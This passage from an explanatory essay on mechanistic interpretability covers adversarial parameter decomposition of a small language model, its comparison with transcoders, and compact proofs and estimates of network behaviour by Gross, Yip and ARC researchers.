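4. a penalty on subcomponents that are important often
5. the squared entries of the remainder

The exponent p in the third term falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, two subcomponents with an importance of ½ each add a total of ½ to the penalty, which is less than the 1 added by a single subcomponent with an importance of 1. At p = 0.4, the two add about 1.5. By the end of training, the penalty therefore favours a few subcomponents that clearly matter over many that matter slightly.

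The fourth term encourages splitting subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. Splitting one of these in two doesn't reduce the number needed at any token, so it doesn't lower the third term. But a subcomponent that is fully important at s tokens adds about s·log₂(1 + s) to the fourth term. Splitting one that matters at eight tokens into two that matter at four tokens each therefore lowers their total contribution from about 25 to 19.

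### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a small four-layer language model. They decomposed all 24 matrices of its attention layers and MLPs, which contain 28.3 million weights, but not the embeddings, which contain the remaining 39 million or so.

The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were still in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 of them at a single token.

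The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. Apart from the original, every row leaves out the remainder.

| What is switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
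| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

These losses use natural logarithms, so 2.71 is about 3.9 bits per token, and the rise to 2.94 adds about a third of a bit. Pretraining compute recovered is the fraction of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so with only the important subcomponents switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps. The loss falls very slowly late in training, so a rise of just 0.01 reduces the compute recovered to 82%.

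The subcomponents marked unimportant are therefore still useful. Switching all of them back on at a typical token, about 9,800 in total, lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72. The original model needed about 70,000 training steps to make the same improvement. Each may contribute almost nothing at that token, but together they account for most of what the model learned after its early training.

The opponent's results are worse. After 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, the divergence between the altered model's probabilities and the original's was 0.83, which means that tokens the original expects become about 2.3 times less likely on average. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so weakening only "unimportant" subcomponents can leave the model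 far worse than one that guesses at random. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to withstand every such attack, but they expect that a better method could withstand much stronger ones.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The explanation of a single prediction also depends heavily on the opponent. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways.

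The first search looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps "her" likely when all the others are switched off. It found six, which form two paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next token through the attention in layer 3. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

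These six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 89.5%, much higher than the original model does. When the opponent chose the strengths of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.05%. The explanation is readable but incomplete, because the six are enough to predict "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else.

The second search included the opponent and found 150 subcomponents. With these, the probability of "her" under attack was 44.3%, so even this set is missing something. Bushnaq and colleagues followed the set's two strongest paths, which match the paths in the smaller set, and didn't try to understand the rest. They think most earlier circuit searches probably have the same problem as their first search, because those searches didn't test for harmful combinations either. The indirect-object circuit, for example, scored well over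 100% in some tests.

### Attention and editing

Unlike transcoder graphs, a parameter decomposition includes the attention matrices, so it can help explain why a model attends to one token rather than another. A head computes its attention scores with two matrices, one applied to the current token (the query) and one to the earlier token (the key). Decomposing both matrices splits each score into a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents.

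In layer 1 of the small model, several heads attend to recent tokens, mainly because of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important at more than 96% of tokens. Removing this pair's contribution destroys the attention to recent tokens in every head that had a substantial amount of it. A circuit made of whole heads would show this single mechanism as several separate ones.

Since subcomponents are pieces of the real weights, researchers can also edit them. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They replaced its output list u so that the model would continue with the letter "o" to make a surprised face, a task they say they chose because it looked easy. The edit worked, but it changed some predictions elsewhere. Training a small add-on to the same matrix with 947 examples gave the same result with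 fewer side effects. An add-on trained with ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticon but more in other text.

### The comparison with transcoders

To compare their method with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active parts, the loss rose less with subcomponents than with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP, or the weights those parts contain.

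The comparison was arguably unfair, because the subcomponents were trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match the output of each MLP. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders to match the final output, under two conditions. In one, each transcoder received the input its MLP gets in the original model, and in the other, its input included the errors of the transcoders before it. They then tested each version under both conditions.

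| | Rise in loss with original inputs | Rise in loss with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders now match or beat the subcomponents when the test resembles their training, but they fail badly when it doesn't. A transcoder trained on inputs with errors apparently learns to compensate for those errors as well as to imitate its MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues think their method has higher loss in some tests because it represents the mechanism more faithfully. This is plausible, since the subcomponents can only use pieces of the original matrices. But they also say that training the subcomponents with many combinations of strengths already covers conditions similar to both tests,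 so the subcomponents' stable results are only partial evidence that the mechanism is right.

### A lookup table made of weights

Parts can add up to the original weights and still have nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate part for every input in the data, each of which reproduces the network's output on that input by itself. One more part, marked as unimportant on every input, is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the other parts.

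Take a network that computes wx + b, where training has set w to 3 and b to 0, and suppose it only ever receives the inputs 1 and 2. Its outputs are 3 and 6. The decomposition could be:

| Part | w | b | Marked important for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | x = 1 |
| B | 0 | 6 | x = 2 |
| C | 3 | −9 | no input |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | |

Part A alone gives 3, the right output for x = 1, and part B alone gives 6, the right output for x = 2. The parts add up to the network's real weights, and each input needs only one of them. But the network multiplies its input by 3, while A and B ignore the input and return a stored answer. Someone could construct A and B from a list of the network's outputs without looking at its weights, and they wouldn't help predict the output for x = 5.

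Switching off all the unimportant parts at once doesn't reveal the problem, but leaving some of them on does. For x = 1, part B is marked unimportant, so leaving it on should make no difference, but A and B together give 9 instead of 3. To pass the test, a part must leave the output unchanged on every input for which it is marked unimportant, which a part that stores a single answer can't do.

This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should give the right output on both, because the parts each set adds to the other are unimportant for the other's input. In the lookup table, A and B together give 9 for both inputs. With a good decomposition, researchers could start with single prompts, merge their explanations into an account of, for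 example, how the model closes brackets, and continue until they had covered the whole model. Transcoder explanations of single prompts are not guaranteed to combine in this way.

It is unclear whether the current decomposition is good enough for this. Merging explanations means switching on many supposedly unimportant parts, and some choices of strengths for those parts wreck the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much adversarial robustness the decomposition needs, but suggest that it should at least withstand the combinations researchers are likely to use in practice.

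There is some evidence that the requirement works against lookup tables. A method that memorised inputs should use any extra subcomponents it was given. Bushnaq and colleagues ran theirs with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents as in the main experiment, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their available features. When a per-layer transcoder's dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 32,000, 57% of the features in the smaller dictionary had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests that they had split into narrower versions. The corresponding figure for subcomponents was 2.7%.

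But if the method runs twice with different random seeds, it finds quite different subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. For the lists u and v separately, the averages were 0.48 and 0.52. The features of ordinary per-layer transcoders were much more consistent, at 0.81, although those trained on the final output reached only 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, researchers could divide the same computation into different subcomponents without being wrong.

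### What gets shorter

A subcomponent of an attention matrix has 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, and a subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 9,972 subcomponents in use contain between 19 and 37 million numbers in total, depending on how many there are of each kind. This range is based on Bushnaq and colleagues' figures for the number in use in each layer, the number available for each matrix, and the exact counts for the attention matrices in layer 1.

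| | Numbers | Compared with the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights of the 24 matrices | 28.3 million | 100% |
| All 38,912 subcomponents | 121 million | 428% |
| The 9,972 in use | 19 to 37 million | 66% to 132% |
| The 205 needed at one token | 0.3 to 0.8 million | 1% to 3% |

So the decomposition may be somewhat shorter or longer than the weights it describes. Recovering the exact weights, and therefore the exact function, also requires the remainder, another 28.3 million numbers. These are small, so each needs fewer bits for the same absolute precision, but the decomposition and remainder together are unlikely to be meaningfully shorter than the original weights. As with the five columns in the toy network, the subcomponents reduce the part needed for each input but not the total size.

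The account of a single token is much shorter, though its length depends on what the receiver already has. A receiver with no information about the matrices needs all the numbers in the 205 subcomponents, which take 5 to 13 million bits at 16 bits per number. A receiver who already has all 9,972 subcomponents only needs to know which 205 to use, which takes about 1,400 bits. Bushnaq and colleagues consider both kinds of receiver when they group subcomponents that tend to be important together. Larger groups make it quicker to specify which subcomponents matter for an input, but the receiver then has to look at weights that may not matter for that input.

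Neither figure includes the work of finding the 205 subcomponents. The network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. The receiver can run the language model without this network, but needs either the network or a slow search to find which subcomponents matter for a new text.

The short account is also only approximate. It predicts text as well as a model an eighth of the way through its training, and the weaker contributions it leaves out are spread over thousands of other subcomponents. This is roughly what we would expect from Lillicrap and Kording's heavy tail, although a better decomposition might reduce the loss.

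Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write labels of about eight words each for 10,000 subcomponents, such as "opening parentheses, brackets, braces, and quotes". Together, the labels would fill a book of up to 80,000 words. Nobody could rebuild the model from them, because each label describes when a subcomponent matters but leaves out most of what its two lists of numbers do.

### Short lists of weights and simple computations

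Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the network's computation, and they admit that a short description of the weights it uses is only a proxy for this. A short description can still specify a complicated computation, as the short program for perfect play at Go does. Similarly, an input might need only a few subcomponents that interact in a complicated way. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they don't claim that their penalties on rank and frequency are the best substitutes.

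Most of the difficulty arises at the neurons. Suppose two subcomponents each send 0.6 to a neuron that computes ReLU(z − 1). Either one alone gives an output of 0, because 0.6 is less than 1, but together they give 0.2. Knowing that both subcomponents are important doesn't reveal that the neuron responds only to the combination. In the small language model, thousands of neurons can combine subcomponents this way.

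Like transcoder graphs, the graphs for predictions such as "her" show how strongly one part influences another on a particular prompt, but not the rule for how the second depends on the first. They therefore don't describe these interactions, and no one could calculate the model's output from them without also having the model.

The interactions between subcomponents may be manageable. If a model uses the same MLP to recall where the Eiffel Tower is and to count months, training should discourage interference between the two tasks. Bushnaq and colleagues checked how often pairs of subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs rarely did, while a small number of subcomponents interacted with nearly all the others. The next layer had many more interactions, and the researchers suspect that its decomposition is partly faulty.

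## Proofs about behaviour: what unexplained weights cost

Adversarial parameter decomposition searches for harmful combinations of the parts marked unimportant, but the search can miss the worst ones. A mathematical proof can rule out all harmful combinations without an explanation of every weight.

To prove that the 100-neuron network computes |x| between −1 and 1, you check that two neurons have the right weights and that the biases of the other 98 are negative enough to keep them inactive in this range. You don't need to run the network or know where those 98 neurons have their bends.

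Now suppose that the 98 neurons fire a little near the ends of the range, and that each adds or subtracts at most 0.001. The output is always within 98 × 0.001 = 0.098 of |x|. This bound is correct but too loose. A neuron with a negative bias fires only for positive x if its input weight is positive, and only for negative x if its input weight is negative. If there are 49 of each kind, the error never exceeds 0.049. You can prove this tighter bound only if you know more about the neurons than how much each can add or subtract.

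### Grading explanations by their proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose turning an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close b comes to the true accuracy.

Such a proof consists of a program that computes b from the network's weights, and an argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the program as a verifier that takes both the weights and the explanation as input, and recommends the method for any explanation of a network's causal mechanism.

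Two extreme proofs require no understanding of the network. Running it on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but usually takes far too long. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, but this is trivially true of any network. A good explanation of the network makes it possible to prove a high lower bound on accuracy with much less work than running every input.

If the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the proof has to assume that this part does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, but with the part's values replaced by the most damaging ones instead of zeros or averages.

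### The largest of four numbers

They tested the idea on 151 small transformers, trained with different random seeds to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. Their average accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences is 99.92%.

The networks all work in much the same way. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The last number in the sequence also affects the output slightly through a path that bypasses the head.

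One of the proof strategies uses the fact that an attention head adds up separate contributions from the numbers it reads. Take the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, and ask whether the network could wrongly prefer 49 to 50. For each number t in the sequence, let s(t) be its attention score and v(t) the amount by which copying t favours 49 over 50. Let u be the amount by which the direct route from the last number favours 49. If we ignore the small effect of the numbers' positions, the network prefers 49 only if

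T(10) + T(20) + T(50) + T(30) > 0, where T(t) = exp(s(t))·(v(t) + u)

This sum is the average of the sums for two simpler sequences, 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. If both sums are negative, so is their average, and the network doesn't output 49 for the original sequence either. The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the largest number, the last number and a third one. To account for position, the program uses the worst-case order.

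Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It shows that the networks are at least 95.3% accurate on average. The bound is below the true accuracy because when one of the simpler sequences fails, the program must also count its more complicated neighbours as wrong, even if the network gets them right.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. A number that is 10 less than the largest gets less than 1/200,000 as much attention, so its exact value hardly matters. The program can treat all sufficiently small numbers alike by assuming each is the most harmful one. Gross and colleagues built 100 variants of this sub-cubic proof. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the 151 networks.

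| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

The counts of operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two, so small differences between them mean little. The last proof keeps only the strongest pattern in the attention scores, that larger numbers get more attention, and bounds the rest.

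The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running every sequence and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is only 16 times shorter than the cubic one and loses another 25 points. Much of the loss comes from taking the worst case of two components separately, as in the 100-neuron network, where no single input makes all 98 neurons fire. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by splitting the components differently. Without that change, the sub-cubic bound is only 34.9%.

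The cubic proof's advantage over running every input grows with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%.

More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. Among proofs that simplify the attention scores in the same way, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose scores were close to the simple pattern. But across different kinds of proof, those that used more of the explanation tended to have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, because a shorter account usually loses more information, however good it is.

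Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations. Earlier studies disagreed about the algorithm that small networks use to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes another explanation and reports that it gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier explanations do. This comparison is stricter than checking which circuits reproduce the output, because many conflicting circuits can pass that test.

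### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table shows each proof's *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation's structural assumptions are right.

Running every sequence requires no assumptions about the network, so its behaviour could be any table with 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ sequences, which has 64⁵, or about 1.1 billion, free numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the network combines five smaller tables, such as one for the attention between each pair of numbers and one for what the head outputs when it attends to each number. Together these tables have 12,800 entries, which rounds to the 16,000 shown.

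The network has only 8,320 weights, but the cubic proof leaves more numbers than that unexplained, because it treats the entries of the five tables as independent even though the network computes them all from the same weights. Even the last proof in the table leaves about 4,000 numbers unexplained, half the number of weights, although the network's task can be described in three letters, "max".

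Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying. They can see that the head copies the number it attends to, but they don't understand how the weights copy 64 different numbers using an internal list of only 32. The program therefore has to multiply out the matrices and check the result.

### How worst cases add up

Even a small unexplained part of a network can make the bound in a proof too loose to be useful. Suppose 10,000 unexplained effects each change an output by 0.001, in random directions. Together they typically change it by about 0.1, but a proof that ignores their directions has to allow for a change of 10.

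Gross and colleagues encountered this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several weight matrices together. Simplifying the product causes only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. If the leftover weights are effectively random, multiplying the matrices may be the only way to find out how large the error is.

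Errors also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features trained to reconstruct the activity of many layers at once. This could save researchers from having to write a new proof by hand for each network. The error bound after layer ℓ is

ε(ℓ) ≤ K(ℓ)·ε(ℓ−1) + δ(ℓ)

Here δ(ℓ) is the new error at that layer, and K(ℓ) is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error of a single layer, even though the real error may hardly grow.

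The method gives a useful bound within a single MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories, but not for the whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from interactions between features. The proof uses only the strongest feature at each neuron and bounds the effect of the others, but in an ordinary crosscoder the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total size of the features at a neuron. An extra training penalty raised this to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by 20%.

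### Modular addition as a sum of rectangles

The networks that find the largest number have no MLPs, which are harder to explain. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the MLP of a small transformer that adds numbers as on a 59-hour clock, so that 40 + 30 = 11.

Earlier researchers had worked out this MLP's inputs and outputs. The network places each number on a few circles, at an angle of k times the number, where k differs between circles and sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. When it averages the points for a and b, the result points in the direction k(a + b)/2 or the opposite direction. The MLP then doubles the angle, which gives k(a + b) in both cases because the two directions differ by half a turn.

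However, those researchers had established the doubling by running the MLP on every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues call this a null interpretation. It gives a correct table of inputs and outputs but doesn't shorten the computation, which is still proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. One of the layer's matrices has 512 × 128 = 65,536 weights, so applying that matrix to all 59² = 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications.

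Yip and colleagues aim for work proportional to the number of inputs plus the number of weights, which here would be about 69,000 steps. They consider this the theoretical limit, because a program has to read the weights at least once.

To get there, they treat the neurons as rectangles under a curve. Each neuron on a given circle has its own angle φ. Apart from a factor that all these neurons share, it adds the following to the score of a possible answer c:

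w·ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(kc + 2φ)

This is the area of a rectangle with width w, whose height is the value of a curve at φ. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the rectangles together approximate the area under the whole curve. Calculus gives this area as

⅔·cos(k(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is the right answer. The explanation therefore replaces a sum over many neurons with one formula.

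The rectangles can differ from the true area by only a limited amount, because the curve never changes by more than 2 per unit of φ, whatever a, b and c are. If a rectangle is 0.05 wide and centred on its neuron's angle, its area is off by at most 0.00125. Adding up these limits for all the neurons gives one bound that holds for every input, without running the MLP.

In the main network, which uses four circles, the bounds on the error ranged from 48% to 70% of the average size of the result, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% is better than assuming that the neurons contribute nothing, but these are still more than ten times too high. Yip and colleagues explain that the overlaps and gaps between rectangles partly cancel out, but they don't know how to calculate this efficiently. Their bounds also leave out some smaller terms, so they don't yet prove anything about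 the accuracy of the whole network.

The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different seeds, and in 100 of them each neuron wrote to the same circle it read from, as the explanation requires. Those 100 networks used 358 circles in total, and for 82% of the circles the actual errors were all below a tenth.

### Reading every weight without interpreting it

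A proof about a particular network has to depend on its weights. If the program skips a weight, the proof has to hold for every value that weight could have. In the 100-neuron network, for example, the program can skip the output weight of a neuron that never fires. But most weights would spoil the output if they were large enough, so the program has to read them, and the proof can't be much shorter than the list of weights.

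However, the program can read a weight without anyone interpreting it. For example, it can check that a bias is negative enough, or add a rectangle's error to a running total. For each unexplained part, the program must either calculate exactly what that part does, which makes the proof longer, or assume the worst case, which makes the bound looser.

Proof length is therefore a different measure from description length. Here it consists almost entirely of running time, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores. The word "max" describes what the small transformers do, but proving that a network gives the same answer as "max" on at least 95% of sequences takes 34 million operations. That 95% is a guaranteed minimum over all possible sequences, whereas the earlier figures for students, circuits and transcoders came from samples.

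### Small networks and strict bounds

The clearest objection is that these networks are tiny and their tasks have simple answers. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method can work for larger models. They regard this as the general problem of whether interpretability will scale, and see proofs as a way to measure progress on it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the gap between a replacement network and GPT-2 one layer at a time, but its verifiers don't yet scale to the full model.

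Proofs of accuracy also need a formal definition of the right answer. The largest of four numbers is easy to define formally, but nobody has formally defined what makes a photograph show a cat. Researchers could use a fixed set of labelled photographs instead, but the proof would then cover only those photographs.

Worst-case bounds may also be stricter than necessary, because small random effects mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with guarantees about the typical case.

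### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, is working on this alternative. It wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this could help. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸, instead of running the roughly 10¹⁸ random inputs needed to see the disaster once.

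ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, it holds that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than its weights, that lets an algorithm match the accuracy of random sampling in the same amount of time. The algorithm must work out its estimate from the network's structure rather than assume that a few inputs are typical. It must also answer many questions about the network, because an explanation for only one question could just state the answer. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, raises the possibility of using the principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

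This explanation doesn't have to be shorter than the weights, readable by a person, or able to give a reason for everything. ARC gives the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits but uses only the first ten, and happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation identifies which bits matter. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, so the algorithm tries all the combinations and counts the 1s.

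Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for networks with random weights and inputs drawn at random from a bell curve. Their method tracks the distribution of the neurons' activity layer by layer. The simplest version tracks averages and spreads. For example, if the total input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output can be calculated as about 0.4 without running the network. More accurate versions also track how the neurons vary together and how far their activity departs from a bell curve.

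For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat random sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rare events. Random weights are almost certainly incompressible and implement no algorithm that anyone could describe, yet their average effect is predictable. So even when a network's weights can't be compressed or interpreted, some questions about the network may not be hard to answer.

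Trained networks are harder, because training creates relationships between the weights that the method would have to account for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and the extension to trained networks is still to be done. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's eventual hope of estimating the probability of catastrophic failure from a model's weights and training the model to reduce it.

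An estimate gives less certainty than a proof. Wu and colleagues' theorem bounds the average error over random choices of weights, so the error for a particular network could be much larger. Training might make thousands of small effects all push in the same direction. A worst-case proof allows for this, but an estimate that treats the effects as unrelated would miss it.
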